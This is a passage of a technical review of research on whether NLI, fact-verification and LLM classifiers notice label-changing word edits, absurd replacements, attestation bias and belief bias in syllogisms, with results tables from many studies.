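The researchers checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand. The correct answer had changed in every pair from MultiNLI and from RTE, a small dataset with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. In SNLI, "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the pairs, so the researchers left SNLI out. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same photo, and many of its captions mention a man or a woman, so two random captions often contradict each other.

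Fine-tuned models from the BERT and T5 families changed 97–100% of their answers on RTE but only 47–82% on MultiNLI. This partly matches the hypothesis-only results. A model trained on MultiNLI hypotheses alone reached 61.7% accuracy, against 35.4% for always choosing the most common label, while RTE hypotheses helped much less. But on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, models trained on part of the input did very well, and models trained on all of it still changed at least 97.6% of their answers after a swap. So a model given the full text doesn't necessarily rely on a shortcut in the data.

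The labels may explain some of the difference between RTE and MultiNLI. RTE's "non-entailment" label covers both unrelated and contradictory sentences, so a model can't lose points by confusing the two. On MultiNLI, a model counts as inattentive if it answers "contradiction" both before and after a swap that leaves the sentences unrelated.

As the number of examples in GPT-3's prompt rose from none to three per label, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but the share of answers it changed after a swap fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the benchmark, but that alone wouldn't explain why it did so well on swapped premises when its prompt had no examples. The model dates from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current LLMs, but they show that a model's accuracy can rise while its attention to the premise falls.

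Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised T5-large's score from 71.5% to 99.7% without lowering its ordinary accuracy. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a model can recognise most swapped pairs by their lack of shared words, and Elazar and colleagues warn that a model doing this can get a nearly perfect score. One-word edits are harder to pass by relying on word overlap.

The test also leaves out pairs that the model first labeled neutral. It needs a label for unrelated texts, so it doesn't suit a classifier that can only answer "supported" or "refuted". The paper describes its score both as accuracy and as the share of answers that change. These can differ in three-label NLI, where going from "entailment" to "contradiction" changes the answer but doesn't make it correct.

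The test changes the correct label, but both sentences are usually believable, so it gives only indirect evidence about absurd edits. It is most useful as a quick first screen. A classifier that keeps its answer when the whole premise changes will probably also keep it when "wheat" becomes "gravel", and that second failure has little to do with commonsense.

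## Results for classifiers trained on one benchmark

Fine-tuned classifiers usually lose accuracy when a small edit changes the correct label. In studies from 2018 to 2020, the loss was often 20 points or more, and some models did no better than guessing. Later models have nearly closed the gap on sentiment but not on NLI. This evidence is only indirect for edits that break commonsense, because none of the main test sets uses edits chosen to be absurd, and some researchers removed nonsensical sentences.

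### Fact verification with every claim used twice

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used FEVER to build the test set closest to the bakery example. FEVER's claims often reveal the label, and BERT trained on the claims alone labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label.

To remove the clues in the claims, the researchers wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair. The new pair states a contrary fact but has the same label as the original. Crossing the two pairs then gives two more with the opposite label, as in this example (with the evidence shortened):

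| Pair | Claim | Evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | supported |
| New | Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | supported |
| Crossed | Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | refuted |
| Crossed | Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | refuted |

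Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each label, so no phrase in either one predicts the label. A classifier that uses only the claim therefore gets exactly half of the four pairs right.

The researchers did this for 239 FEVER pairs, which made 956 pairs in total. Two annotators labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time. Three classifiers trained on FEVER scored far lower on these pairs than on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims. NSMN, the leading system in a FEVER competition, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. ESIM, an older network built from LSTMs, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%, and BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

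The classifiers probably used the evidence, though not reliably. Their scores are close to 50%, which is what a claim-only classifier would get on all four pairs in a set. However, the paper's results table covers the "generated" pairs, which seems to mean only the three new pairs in each set. A claim-only classifier that had labelled the original pair correctly would score 33% on those three, because it would get the original claim wrong when the evidence changed and would get one of the two pairs with the new claim wrong.

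A world-knowledge prior could also explain some of the errors, because the new evidence contradicts real facts. Roth is English, for example, and the new evidence in another set denies that Aristotle ever visited Athens. Schuster and colleagues checked this by training a simpler claim-only model twice, once with pretrained word embeddings, which carry some knowledge of the world, and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained embeddings and 54.1% with the random ones, so the knowledge added only about three points. They avoided BERT for this check because it had already been trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims, so the result doesn't show how strong BERT's own prior was.

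The statement that Tim Roth is American is false but not absurd, and many of the new sentences differ from the originals by several words, so these results are indirect evidence about absurd word changes. But the crossing method would work just as well for such changes. Crossing the wheat claim and evidence with a gravel claim and evidence would give four pairs, and a classifier that always followed its prior would misclassify exactly the two with gravel in the evidence.

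### One-word changes in NLI

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) introduced 8,193 sentence pairs that differ by a single word or short phrase. Each premise comes from SNLI's training set, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with that word or phrase replaced. For example, "a man holding a saxophone" becomes "a man holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the premise. All the replacement words appear in SNLI's training data, so a model can't fail just because a word is new to it.

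The researchers also removed nonsensical sentences, which makes the evidence indirect. A program discarded sentences where the new word formed a two-word sequence that is rare on Wikipedia, as when "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Crowd workers then rejected remaining sentences that were incorrect or ungrammatical.

Three neural models trained on SNLI scored 84.7–87.9% on SNLI's own test set but 51.9–65.6% on the new pairs, where the researchers estimated human accuracy at 94.1%. A fourth model, which also used word relations from the WordNet database, fell only from 88.6% to 83.5%.

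Contradictions make up 7,164 of the test set's pairs, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, better than every system in the study. Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set as a main benchmark. But the imbalance makes the models' errors more informative. The models correctly labeled 86–99.7% of the synonym pairs as entailment but often failed on contradictions. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to the large overlap between the two sentences in each pair.

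How well a model did on a contradiction depended on its training data. ESIM scored 98.5% when at least 100 training contradictions contained the same two words, but 40.2% when none did. The three models without WordNet got 85–96% of colour changes right but only 2–21% of changes to ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" to "16th".

The classifiers were also less accurate when the replacement word was closer in meaning to the original. One model's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 20.2% as the similarity between the two words' embeddings rose from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0. Such a model might therefore do better on "gravel" than on "barley" because "gravel" is less similar to the original word. That would make the commonsense gap negative even if the model were no better at interpreting absurd text.

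In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) showed how a label-preserving test can reward undersensitivity. They swapped two related words between the premise and hypothesis of SNLI training pairs. When the words were antonyms, such as "sunset" and "sunrise", the correct label was still "contradiction" after the swap. ESIM's accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.0% to 93.3%.

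The researchers then replaced one word in an antonym pair with a word related to the other, which changed the label about half the time. For a premise about an elderly woman on a bench, the hypothesis "A young mother sits down" became "An aged mother sits down", which changed the label from contradiction to neutral. ESIM correctly labeled only 55% of the 294 examples whose label changed. In 100 of its 131 errors it kept its old answer, so its stability on the first test came partly from ignoring the edit.

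Pairs in which a general word and a specific one had been swapped were harder still for the models. If a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, it follows that two siblings are on a bridge. When "bridge" and "footbridge" are swapped, the second statement no longer follows from the first, so the label becomes neutral. About 42% of these swaps changed the label. On those, ESIM scored 31.5%, compared with 89.8% on the full set of pairs before the swap, and the other two models scored 50.9% and 27.1%. The original pairs came from the training data, so the models may have partly memorised their labels, and the drop might be smaller on new text.

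Sanchez Carmona and colleagues also found a shortcut based on pairs of words. When they swapped antonyms, one model predicted "contradiction" for 98.5% of the antonym pairs whose new order appears mostly in contradictions in the training data, but for only 20 of the 40 whose new order never appears in the training data. This evidence is also indirect, because the researchers discarded incoherent sentences when they relabelled the edited sentence pairs.

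### Reviews and sentence pairs that people revised

A program that swaps words from a list can make only certain kinds of edit. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to revise 2,440 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced a few words, turning "thoroughly captivating" into "thoroughly mind numbing", while others added sarcasm or changed the star rating. Wang and Culotta later used the same revised reviews to test their antonym method.

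The table gives accuracy on 488 test reviews and their revised versions. All of these models learned only from unrevised reviews.

| Model | Training reviews | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (uses weighted word counts) | 1,700 | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Two-way LSTM | 1,700 | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,700 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |

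The support vector machine had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so the revised reviews kept these words even though their labels had changed. BERT lost only about five points. The researchers suggest that it relied less on such patterns because it had been pretrained on enough varied text.

BERT did much worse on NLI pairs that had been revised to change their label. Workers revised either the hypothesis or the premise of SNLI pairs, once for each of the two other labels. Other workers checked the revised pairs, and about 9% failed. A BERT model trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original test pairs, 74.3% when the hypothesis had changed and 54.3% when the premise had changed.

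BERT scored 54.3% on changed premises, so it was clearly using the premise, but it still missed nearly half of the changes. A model that uses only the hypothesis would score far below the one in three expected from guessing, because the hypothesis stays the same while the correct label always changes. Such a model gets both revisions wrong if it is right about the original pair, and exactly one of the two right if it is wrong about the original. The researchers' hypothesis-only model was right about 69.0% of the originals, so it should score half of the remaining 31.0%, or about 15.5%, on the revisions. Its actual score was 15.4%.

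This evidence is indirect because the workers had to keep the text coherent, and many edits changed more than one word. The revised text may also differ from the originals in ways unrelated to the label. A BERT model trained to tell revised reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of a classifier's drop in accuracy could therefore come from the unusual text rather than the changed label.

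The contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues avoid some of the problems of crowd work. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, edited the test items by hand without looking at any model's answers. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 took about a week or less for most datasets. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets.

| Task (dataset) | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
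|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether a viewpoint supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Which of two events came first (MATRES) | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Whether a sentence is true of two photos (NLVR2) | LXMERT | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

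Consistency isn't comparable between rows, because the number of edits varies. The film reviews have one edited version each, while the BoolQ sets average nearly five, so a BoolQ model has more chances to fail.

The researchers tested themselves on two of these datasets, with different people writing and answering the items. Their accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on the edited film reviews and 1.2 points on PERSPECTRUM, so the models' larger losses are unlikely to come from bad labels or harder text. A good score on a contrast set proves little, because nobody can write every possible edit of an item. Gardner and colleagues therefore describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power.

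MC-TACO, one of the ten datasets, tests commonsense about how long or how often things usually happen. In one item, a man is a "dissolute alcoholic", and drinking every other night is a likely answer. In the edited version, he has very healthy habits, and that answer is no longer likely. RoBERTa's exact-match score fell from 38.0% on the original items to 14.0% on the edited ones. But the edited story is as believable as the original. Gardner and colleagues wanted edited items to resemble the original test data and not to add new kinds of difficulty, which rules out absurd edits, so their evidence on edits that break commonsense is also indirect.

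### Changing one word in a commonsense question

*Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used sentences that break commonsense, but its models were not trained on a labelled benchmark. Each model scored two sentences by the average log-probability of their words, and the sentence with the higher score was taken as its answer. For example, the correct choice between "People usually like wealth" and "People hardly like wealth" is the first, but it becomes the second if "hate" replaces "like" in both.

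The researchers wrote 75 such changes for each of four kinds of edit, including replacing a key word. They called a model consistent if it got both versions right or both wrong. The correct choice switches between versions, so a model that gets only one right has made the same choice both times. This definition of consistency differs from the one used for contrast sets.

When a key word changed, the nine models switched their choice in only 21–44% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. RoBERTa-large did best, at 44%, while BERT-large switched in 27% of cases. With 75 items, the figures for individual models are rough, but all nine were below 50%.

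This is still indirect evidence about the gravel problem. Both before and after the edit, each question pairs a sensible sentence with an absurd one, and the model must pick the sensible one. Knowledge of the world helps with this task but favours the wrong answer in the gravel item.

### Evidence that classifiers do respond

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that some researchers have gone too far in treating NLI models as little more than collections of shortcuts on the basis of low scores on edited text. A strong hypothesis-only score shows that a model could do well without the premise, but a model given the premise may still use it.

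They tested this on items where the temptation to use a shortcut was greatest:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SNLI twice, once with only the hypotheses and once with the full pairs. The two versions scored 70% and 91% on the test set.
2. They selected test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-sequence model had labelled correctly.
3. One researcher rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis alone. The other labelled the result without seeing the old or intended label.
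4. They ran the full model on the new pairs, with no further training.

This gave 300 SNLI items, 50 for each possible change of label. The full model's accuracy was as follows.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. On the same items, the word-sequence model scored 16%, even though it also received the premise. The researchers also edited 300 items from a related task, judging whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 75–76% on those.

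These results show that a model trained on data full of shortcuts can still learn to use the premise, but not that it does so reliably. The average on SNLI is 18 points below the model's ordinary test accuracy, and the model mislabeled most items changed from neutral to entailment. In their second task, Srikanth and Rudinger also found a small group of items on which the model was very confident in the old label and remained so after the edit.

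RoBERTa's 73% on Srikanth and Rudinger's edits is hard to compare with BERT's 54.3% on the revised premises of Kaushik and colleagues, because RoBERTa is a stronger model and the edits differ. Kaushik's workers had to avoid unnecessary changes, while Srikanth and Rudinger sometimes rewrote most of the premise. In one item, a girl looking at a restaurant building becomes a girl enjoying food at her favourite restaurant. A rewrite like that gives a model several clues to the new label, so one-word edits are probably harder.

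A few of their edits are odd enough to be relevant here. One premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, which makes the label entailment. But the researchers didn't rate the edits for plausibility or report results for the odd ones separately, so they provide only indirect evidence about such edits.

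Newer models do better on several of the older test sets. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The table compares the best scores from that paper and from the original studies for models trained without edited texts.

| Test set | Best original score | Best score in 2023 |
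|---|---|---|
| Film reviews revised by crowd workers | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Film reviews edited for contrast sets | 84.2% | 95.7% |
| One-word changes to SNLI sentences | 83.5% | 97.9% |
| SNLI pairs revised by crowd workers | 64.3% | 82.9% |
| BoolQ contrast set | 71.1% | 79.3% |

Sentiment classifiers now seem to handle this kind of edit well. The best one scored only 0.3 points lower on the edited contrast-set reviews than on its ordinary test data. The one-word NLI set, on which the models of 2018 did poorly, is also close to solved, and models of several types and sizes did well on it. The best model scored 97.9%, clearly above the 87.4% it would have got by always answering "contradiction".

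The best model still scored about nine points lower on the crowd-revised SNLI pairs than on its ordinary test data. ANLI was harder, with best scores of 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on its three rounds. These figures make fine-tuned models look somewhat better than they are, because each is the best result among models that had already reached 85% on their ordinary test data. A single model chosen in advance would probably score lower.

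Gupta and colleagues also reran most of the contrast sets with Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on instructions for many tasks. Its consistency was high on film reviews but remained low on the other datasets. On some of these, such as BoolQ, its ordinary score had improved much more than its consistency.

No comparable survey seems to exist for classifiers fine-tuned since then. Zgreabăn and colleagues included recent NLI models in their 2025 tests, but their one-word edits keep the label. A few strange sentences passed their filters, including one about a teenage dog, which has a fluency rating of 5 out of 5 in their annotation guide.

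### Plausible and absurd replacements for the same word

The studies above show that classifiers can miss a changed label. They don't show whether absurdity makes this more likely, because none of them compares plausible and absurd replacements for the same word. Ando and colleagues sorted NLI items by whether they fit common beliefs, but those items differ in more than one word, so any difference in accuracy could have other causes.

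The best early match for this kind of test is in question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer to a question wherever it appeared in a passage. In a passage where Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, one kind of replacement swaps him for another person, such as the designer Mary Quant, and another swaps him for something deliberately nonsensical, such as the United Nations. Both change the correct answer to "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?"

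They scored a model on the questions it had first answered correctly, using a measure of undersensitivity that they call the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + replacement answers)

When the original answer was replaced with another of the same type, a T5 model fine-tuned on the Natural Questions dataset rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The share of original answers rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This suggests that, at least in 2021, a bigger model could be more likely to repeat what it had learned in training.

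The nonsensical replacements come close to direct evidence, but they aren't well matched to the believable, same-type ones. Human graders judged 84% of the same-type replacements grammatical in context, and 16% of the nonsensical ones. The researchers considered correctness poorly defined for the nonsensical passages, so they didn't have people check the correct answers for them. A difference in results between the two kinds of replacement could therefore reflect bad grammar or unclear answers as much as absurdity.

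*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) is a medical study with better controls, but it keeps the label the same. The researchers started with 203 questions about whether a treatment raises or lowers some outcome, with summaries or full reports of clinical trials as evidence. They replaced the treatment with another medical treatment, an invented word, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. They made the replacement in both the question and the evidence, so the trial results still supported the same answer.

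The nine LLMs tested gave much the same answers for bowling balls as for real medicines. Even when prompted to be sceptical, every model had an average rise in "uncertain" answers of less than 13 percentage points. Without the evidence, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" after a replacement, so they had some relevant knowledge, which the evidence seems to have overridden.

This is the opposite of the failure that the gravel item tests for, but Mo and colleagues' test can't rule that failure out. The correct answer never changes, so a model that ignored the treatment's name would look just as faithful to the evidence. The test therefore provides indirect evidence about how LLMs treat absurd neutral edits, but none about undersensitivity.

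*DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small edits to the premises of logic problems, and only some of the edits change the correct answer. It measures undersensitivity (called "inertia" in the paper) separately from oversensitivity, but it doesn't vary how believable the edited premises are.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) includes a small experiment that is the closest to the missing comparison. The researchers replaced one or two values in real tables with slightly or extremely wrong ones. Two LLMs then judged claims that were true or false according to the table. An answer that matched the real-world value instead of the table counted as the model's prior knowledge overriding the evidence.

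When the models could use a tool to work with the table, their remaining errors on extreme values all concerned country populations, while errors on slightly wrong values covered a wider range of subjects. If anything, this suggests that an absurd value is easier to notice than a believable one. But each condition had only 20 claims, and an extreme number isn't always absurd the way gravel bread is. The models were also general-purpose LLMs, and nobody seems to have run such a matched comparison on a classifier fine-tuned for one task.

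## Results for large language models used as classifiers

An LLM that classifies from a prompt has not learned the task from one benchmark's labels, so the habits of that benchmark's writers influence it less. They may still have some influence, because the training text of many LLMs probably includes public benchmarks. But the LLM has learned from far more text about the world than the fine-tuned models in the previous section, and that text mentions bread with wheat very often and almost never with gravel. If an LLM labels the gravel item "supported", the most likely cause is therefore its prior knowledge of the world.

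Nobody seems to have tested prompted classifiers on complete matched sets, which include both plausible and absurd replacements for the same word. Existing tests create conflicts between a text and general knowledge in other ways, and a few come close to direct evidence.

### Attestation bias

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested three LLMs for attestation bias. This is a tendency to answer "entailment" when the training data probably state the hypothesis, whatever the premise. The researchers couldn't search the training data, so they showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested. The test then had four steps:

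1. Take items from Levy/Holt, an NLI dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis each state a relation between the same two things. One premise is "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", and its hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
2. Replace the relation in the premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of things, such as "resided in".
3. Count every answer of "entailment" as an error, because the hypothesis should no longer follow.
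4. Compare the error rate for attested hypotheses with the rate for the others.

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Those two models were trained only to predict text, which suggests that the bias comes from that training and not from later training to follow instructions.

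The researchers checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% did entail the hypothesis. Those faulty items could explain part of the difference if they were more common among true hypotheses. The evidence is also indirect, because a random premise changes the label of an entailed item but is usually believable.

In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the relation and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice", which entails "India exports rice", became "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". The label is still entailment, but GPT-3.5 found only 66.5% of the entailments with rare names and 55.3% with common ones, down from 92.3% with the original names. Part of its original score had therefore depended on familiar facts. Some of the edited sentences are odd, but the edits preserve the label, so the failures are cases of oversensitivity. A tester who replaces a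 famous name may change the model's answer for a reason unrelated to the label.

The models also answered "entailment" more often when the relation in the premise was a rarer phrase than the one in the hypothesis. When placeholders such as "location X" replaced the names, false entailments were 1.6 to 2.0 times as common if the premise had the rarer phrase. The pattern has some basis in language, since specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and often entail them, as "sprint" entails "run". This is another reason to match the frequencies of plausible and absurd words in word-change tests, since a rare absurd word in the premise might push a model towards "entailment" simply because it is rare.

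Splitting the unedited items by whether the attestation bias favors the correct label shows how much the bias lowers performance. In the table, 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. RTE-1 is an older NLI dataset with more varied sentences.

| Model | Levy/Holt, bias points to correct label | Levy/Holt, bias points to wrong label | RTE-1, correct | RTE-1, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5% | 8.1% | 62.1% | 37.4% |
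| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 10.8% | 84.6% | 47.5% |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1% | 31.5% | 87.1% | 83.4% |

On Levy/Holt, two of the models performed close to chance when the bias favored the wrong answer. PaLM lost less than four points on RTE-1, so the drop depends on the dataset as well as the model. A smaller test used a different measure, GPT-4's margin over the best random guesser. That margin was 14.8 points on items where the bias helped and 5.6 points on items where it hurt.

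### Contexts that defy commonsense

*Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) used contexts that describe impossible things, whereas a random premise usually just fails to support the hypothesis. It filled 139 sentence templates, each implying which of two objects is larger, with nouns to make 1,112 sentences. For example, "He found a key in a key box" fits common sense, but "He found a monitor in a key box" doesn't. The model had to say which object was bigger in the situation described.

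| | Ordinary contexts | Absurd contexts | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85.6% | 41.5% | 76.4% |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 72.0% | 34.6% | 70.1% |
| BERT-large | 50.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% |
| People | 81.4% | 79.8% | 79.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-3 did worse than chance on the absurd contexts. BERT-large was near chance in every condition, probably because it had too little knowledge of sizes to help or mislead it. People matched the intended answer about 80% of the time even in ordinary contexts, so some items must be unclear. But absurdity lowered people's accuracy by less than two percentage points and GPT-3's by 44, so unclear items can't explain most of GPT-3's drop.

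Scores also depended on the wording. GPT-3 scored 56.7% on absurd contexts that contained "in" or "into", but 29.6% on those that implied the size relation in other ways, as in "A desk is covered by a handkerchief". People scored 82.9% and 76.9%. Testers should therefore vary how the evidence states the fact that decides the label, or the results may mostly reflect one easy phrasing.

Replacing "key" with "monitor" leaves the box as the larger object, so it is an absurd neutral edit by this report's definitions. But someone who ignores the context and relies on general knowledge will wrongly choose the monitor, the same kind of error that the gravel item causes.

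*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tested whether models could follow the rules of an invented world. After "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", it compared the probabilities of "fish" and "cabbages" as endings to "Families would feed cats with". In the ordinary version, the first sentence began "Because cats are carnivores". On 10,720 generated items of this kind, GPT-3 gave the ending that fit the invented world, such as "cabbages", the higher probability 71.3% of the time in the invented world and 2.5% of the time in the ordinary one. The four smaller models did so 34–67% of the time in the invented world.

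This is close to direct evidence, because the edit changes which ending is right and also describes something that doesn't happen. However, the models completed a sentence instead of choosing a label, and the word "if" marked the situation as imaginary, while the gravel evidence has no such marker.

The word "vegetarians" could also have made "cabbages" more probable by association, without the model using the imagined situation. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the first sentence but continued with "In reality, families feed cats with", which makes "fish" correct again. The share of endings that fit the imagined situation fell from 71.3% to 28.0% for GPT-3. It fell by less than nine percentage points for GPT-2, RoBERTa and MPNet, and rose for BERT, so association explains most of the smaller models' choices. On 128 items adapted from psychology experiments, even GPT-3's share fell only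 from 68.8% to 56.2%.

Absurd edits in classification can have the same problem. If an edited review says the soup was full of nails, a classifier may label it "negative" because "nails" tends to appear in unpleasant sentences. This shortcut is less useful for the wheat claim, since "gravel" has no obvious association with "refuted".

Li and colleagues also found that models were better at following an invented world when, without any context, they more strongly preferred the real-world ending. This is surprising, because prior knowledge might be expected to interfere. The researchers suggest that when a fact appears often in training data, sentences imagining its opposite also appear more often.

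The third early test, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023), compared familiar tasks with versions that changed an assumption, such as arithmetic in base 9. In the logic task, models had to decide whether conclusions followed from premises that fitted or contradicted commonsense. Accuracy fell substantially on the altered versions, with or without step-by-step reasoning, though it usually stayed above chance. Separate questions showed that the models, especially GPT-4, usually understood the altered assumption, so misunderstood instructions don't explain the drop. Because the test changed whole premises rather than isolating a deciding word, it is indirect evidence about word changes.

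The position paper *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) cites this drop as evidence for a general account of LLMs. It argues that LLMs extend patterns from their training data and that the prompt directs which patterns apply. On this account, a text that contradicts commonsense is hard because the training data contain few similar cases. The paper says it would count against this account if a model kept its accuracy when the context ruled out the usual patterns.

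### Belief bias in logic problems

Some models now come close to that result, at least on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 of them to 14 LLMs in a study first released in December 2025. The model had to say whether the conclusion followed. In one kind of conflict, the conclusion follows but is false, as in "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk". In the other, it is true but doesn't follow, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". The researchers measured belief bias, the pull of a believable conclusion, as follows:

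belief bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

Six models scored above 95% overall, and the four best had a bias of less than two points. The average bias was 10.8 points, and the largest was 46.9, for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Two models had a negative bias, meaning they did better when logic and belief conflicted.

The larger figures are misleading, though. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers counted these conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, the group where logic and belief agree contains 64 invalid arguments and only 18 valid ones, while the group where they conflict contains 20 invalid and 58 valid. A program that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, giving it a "belief bias" of 52 points even though it never used believability.

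Llama 3.2 3B came close to rejecting every conclusion, since it accepted only 16% of the valid ones. The last column of the table estimates the gap that each model's general tendency to accept or reject conclusions would produce if believability made no difference.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Measured bias | Gap expected without any belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
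| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 | about +1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 | about +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 | about +2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | about +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | about +43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | about −25 |

Across all 14 models, subtracting the expected gap reduces the average bias from 10.8 points to about 4. The effect on meaningful sentences may be roughly twice that, because half the sentences use invented words and belief can't affect those. Gemma's result also reverses. It accepted most conclusions, valid or not, which hid a belief bias of about 11 points. A general preference for "refuted" can distort a word-change test in the same way.

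The results for the strongest models don't depend on this correction. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.2% of syllogisms correctly when logic and belief conflicted, and Poddar and colleagues found that it nearly always gave the same answer when invented words replaced the real ones, so this failure has almost disappeared in such models. The result may not refute Bonial and colleagues' account, because textbooks describe the valid forms of syllogism in detail, and models could have learned those forms as patterns. It also doesn't settle the gravel question, because judging a standard form of argument is a narrower task than checking a claim against a passage, and the syllogisms were not made by changing one deciding word.

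Believability still affects small models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 4B showed limited reasoning and a strong effect of believability in a competition on judging syllogisms. The competition's score rewarded both accuracy and low sensitivity to believability (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* warns that this score can overpenalise a system with high accuracy and a low effect, because the score is very sensitive and the sample is small. With few items, a handful of errors in one group can look like a bias.

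### Small edits to everyday stories

HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a model chooses the most likely ending to a short description of an everyday event. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,600 such questions in English and Chinese, with seven new variants of each. GPT-4o, the most robust of the 41 LLMs tested, scored 90.0% on the originals and 76.1% on the variants. People scored 96.0% and 96.9%, so the variants weren't harder for them.

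Most of the variants involve a different task, such as identifying the cause of an event or putting sentences in the right order. Two kinds are closer to word-change testing. One edits the context so that a previously wrong ending becomes correct. For example, a woman who was about to lift a barbell changes her mind, so she no longer lifts it over her head. The other adds a negation to the description, such as "The lady will not". These two kinds accounted for more than half of the lost accuracy in almost every model.

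Accuracy on the negated questions averaged 9.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The old correct ending was still among the options, so a model that ignored "not" would choose it and always be wrong. But two features of the test probably exaggerate the failure. First, the intended answer was the least plausible ending, in this case that the woman "swings and lands in her arms", although a woman can also decide not to lift a barbell. Second, for models with public weights, the basic method chose the ending with the highest probability, which favours ordinary endings.

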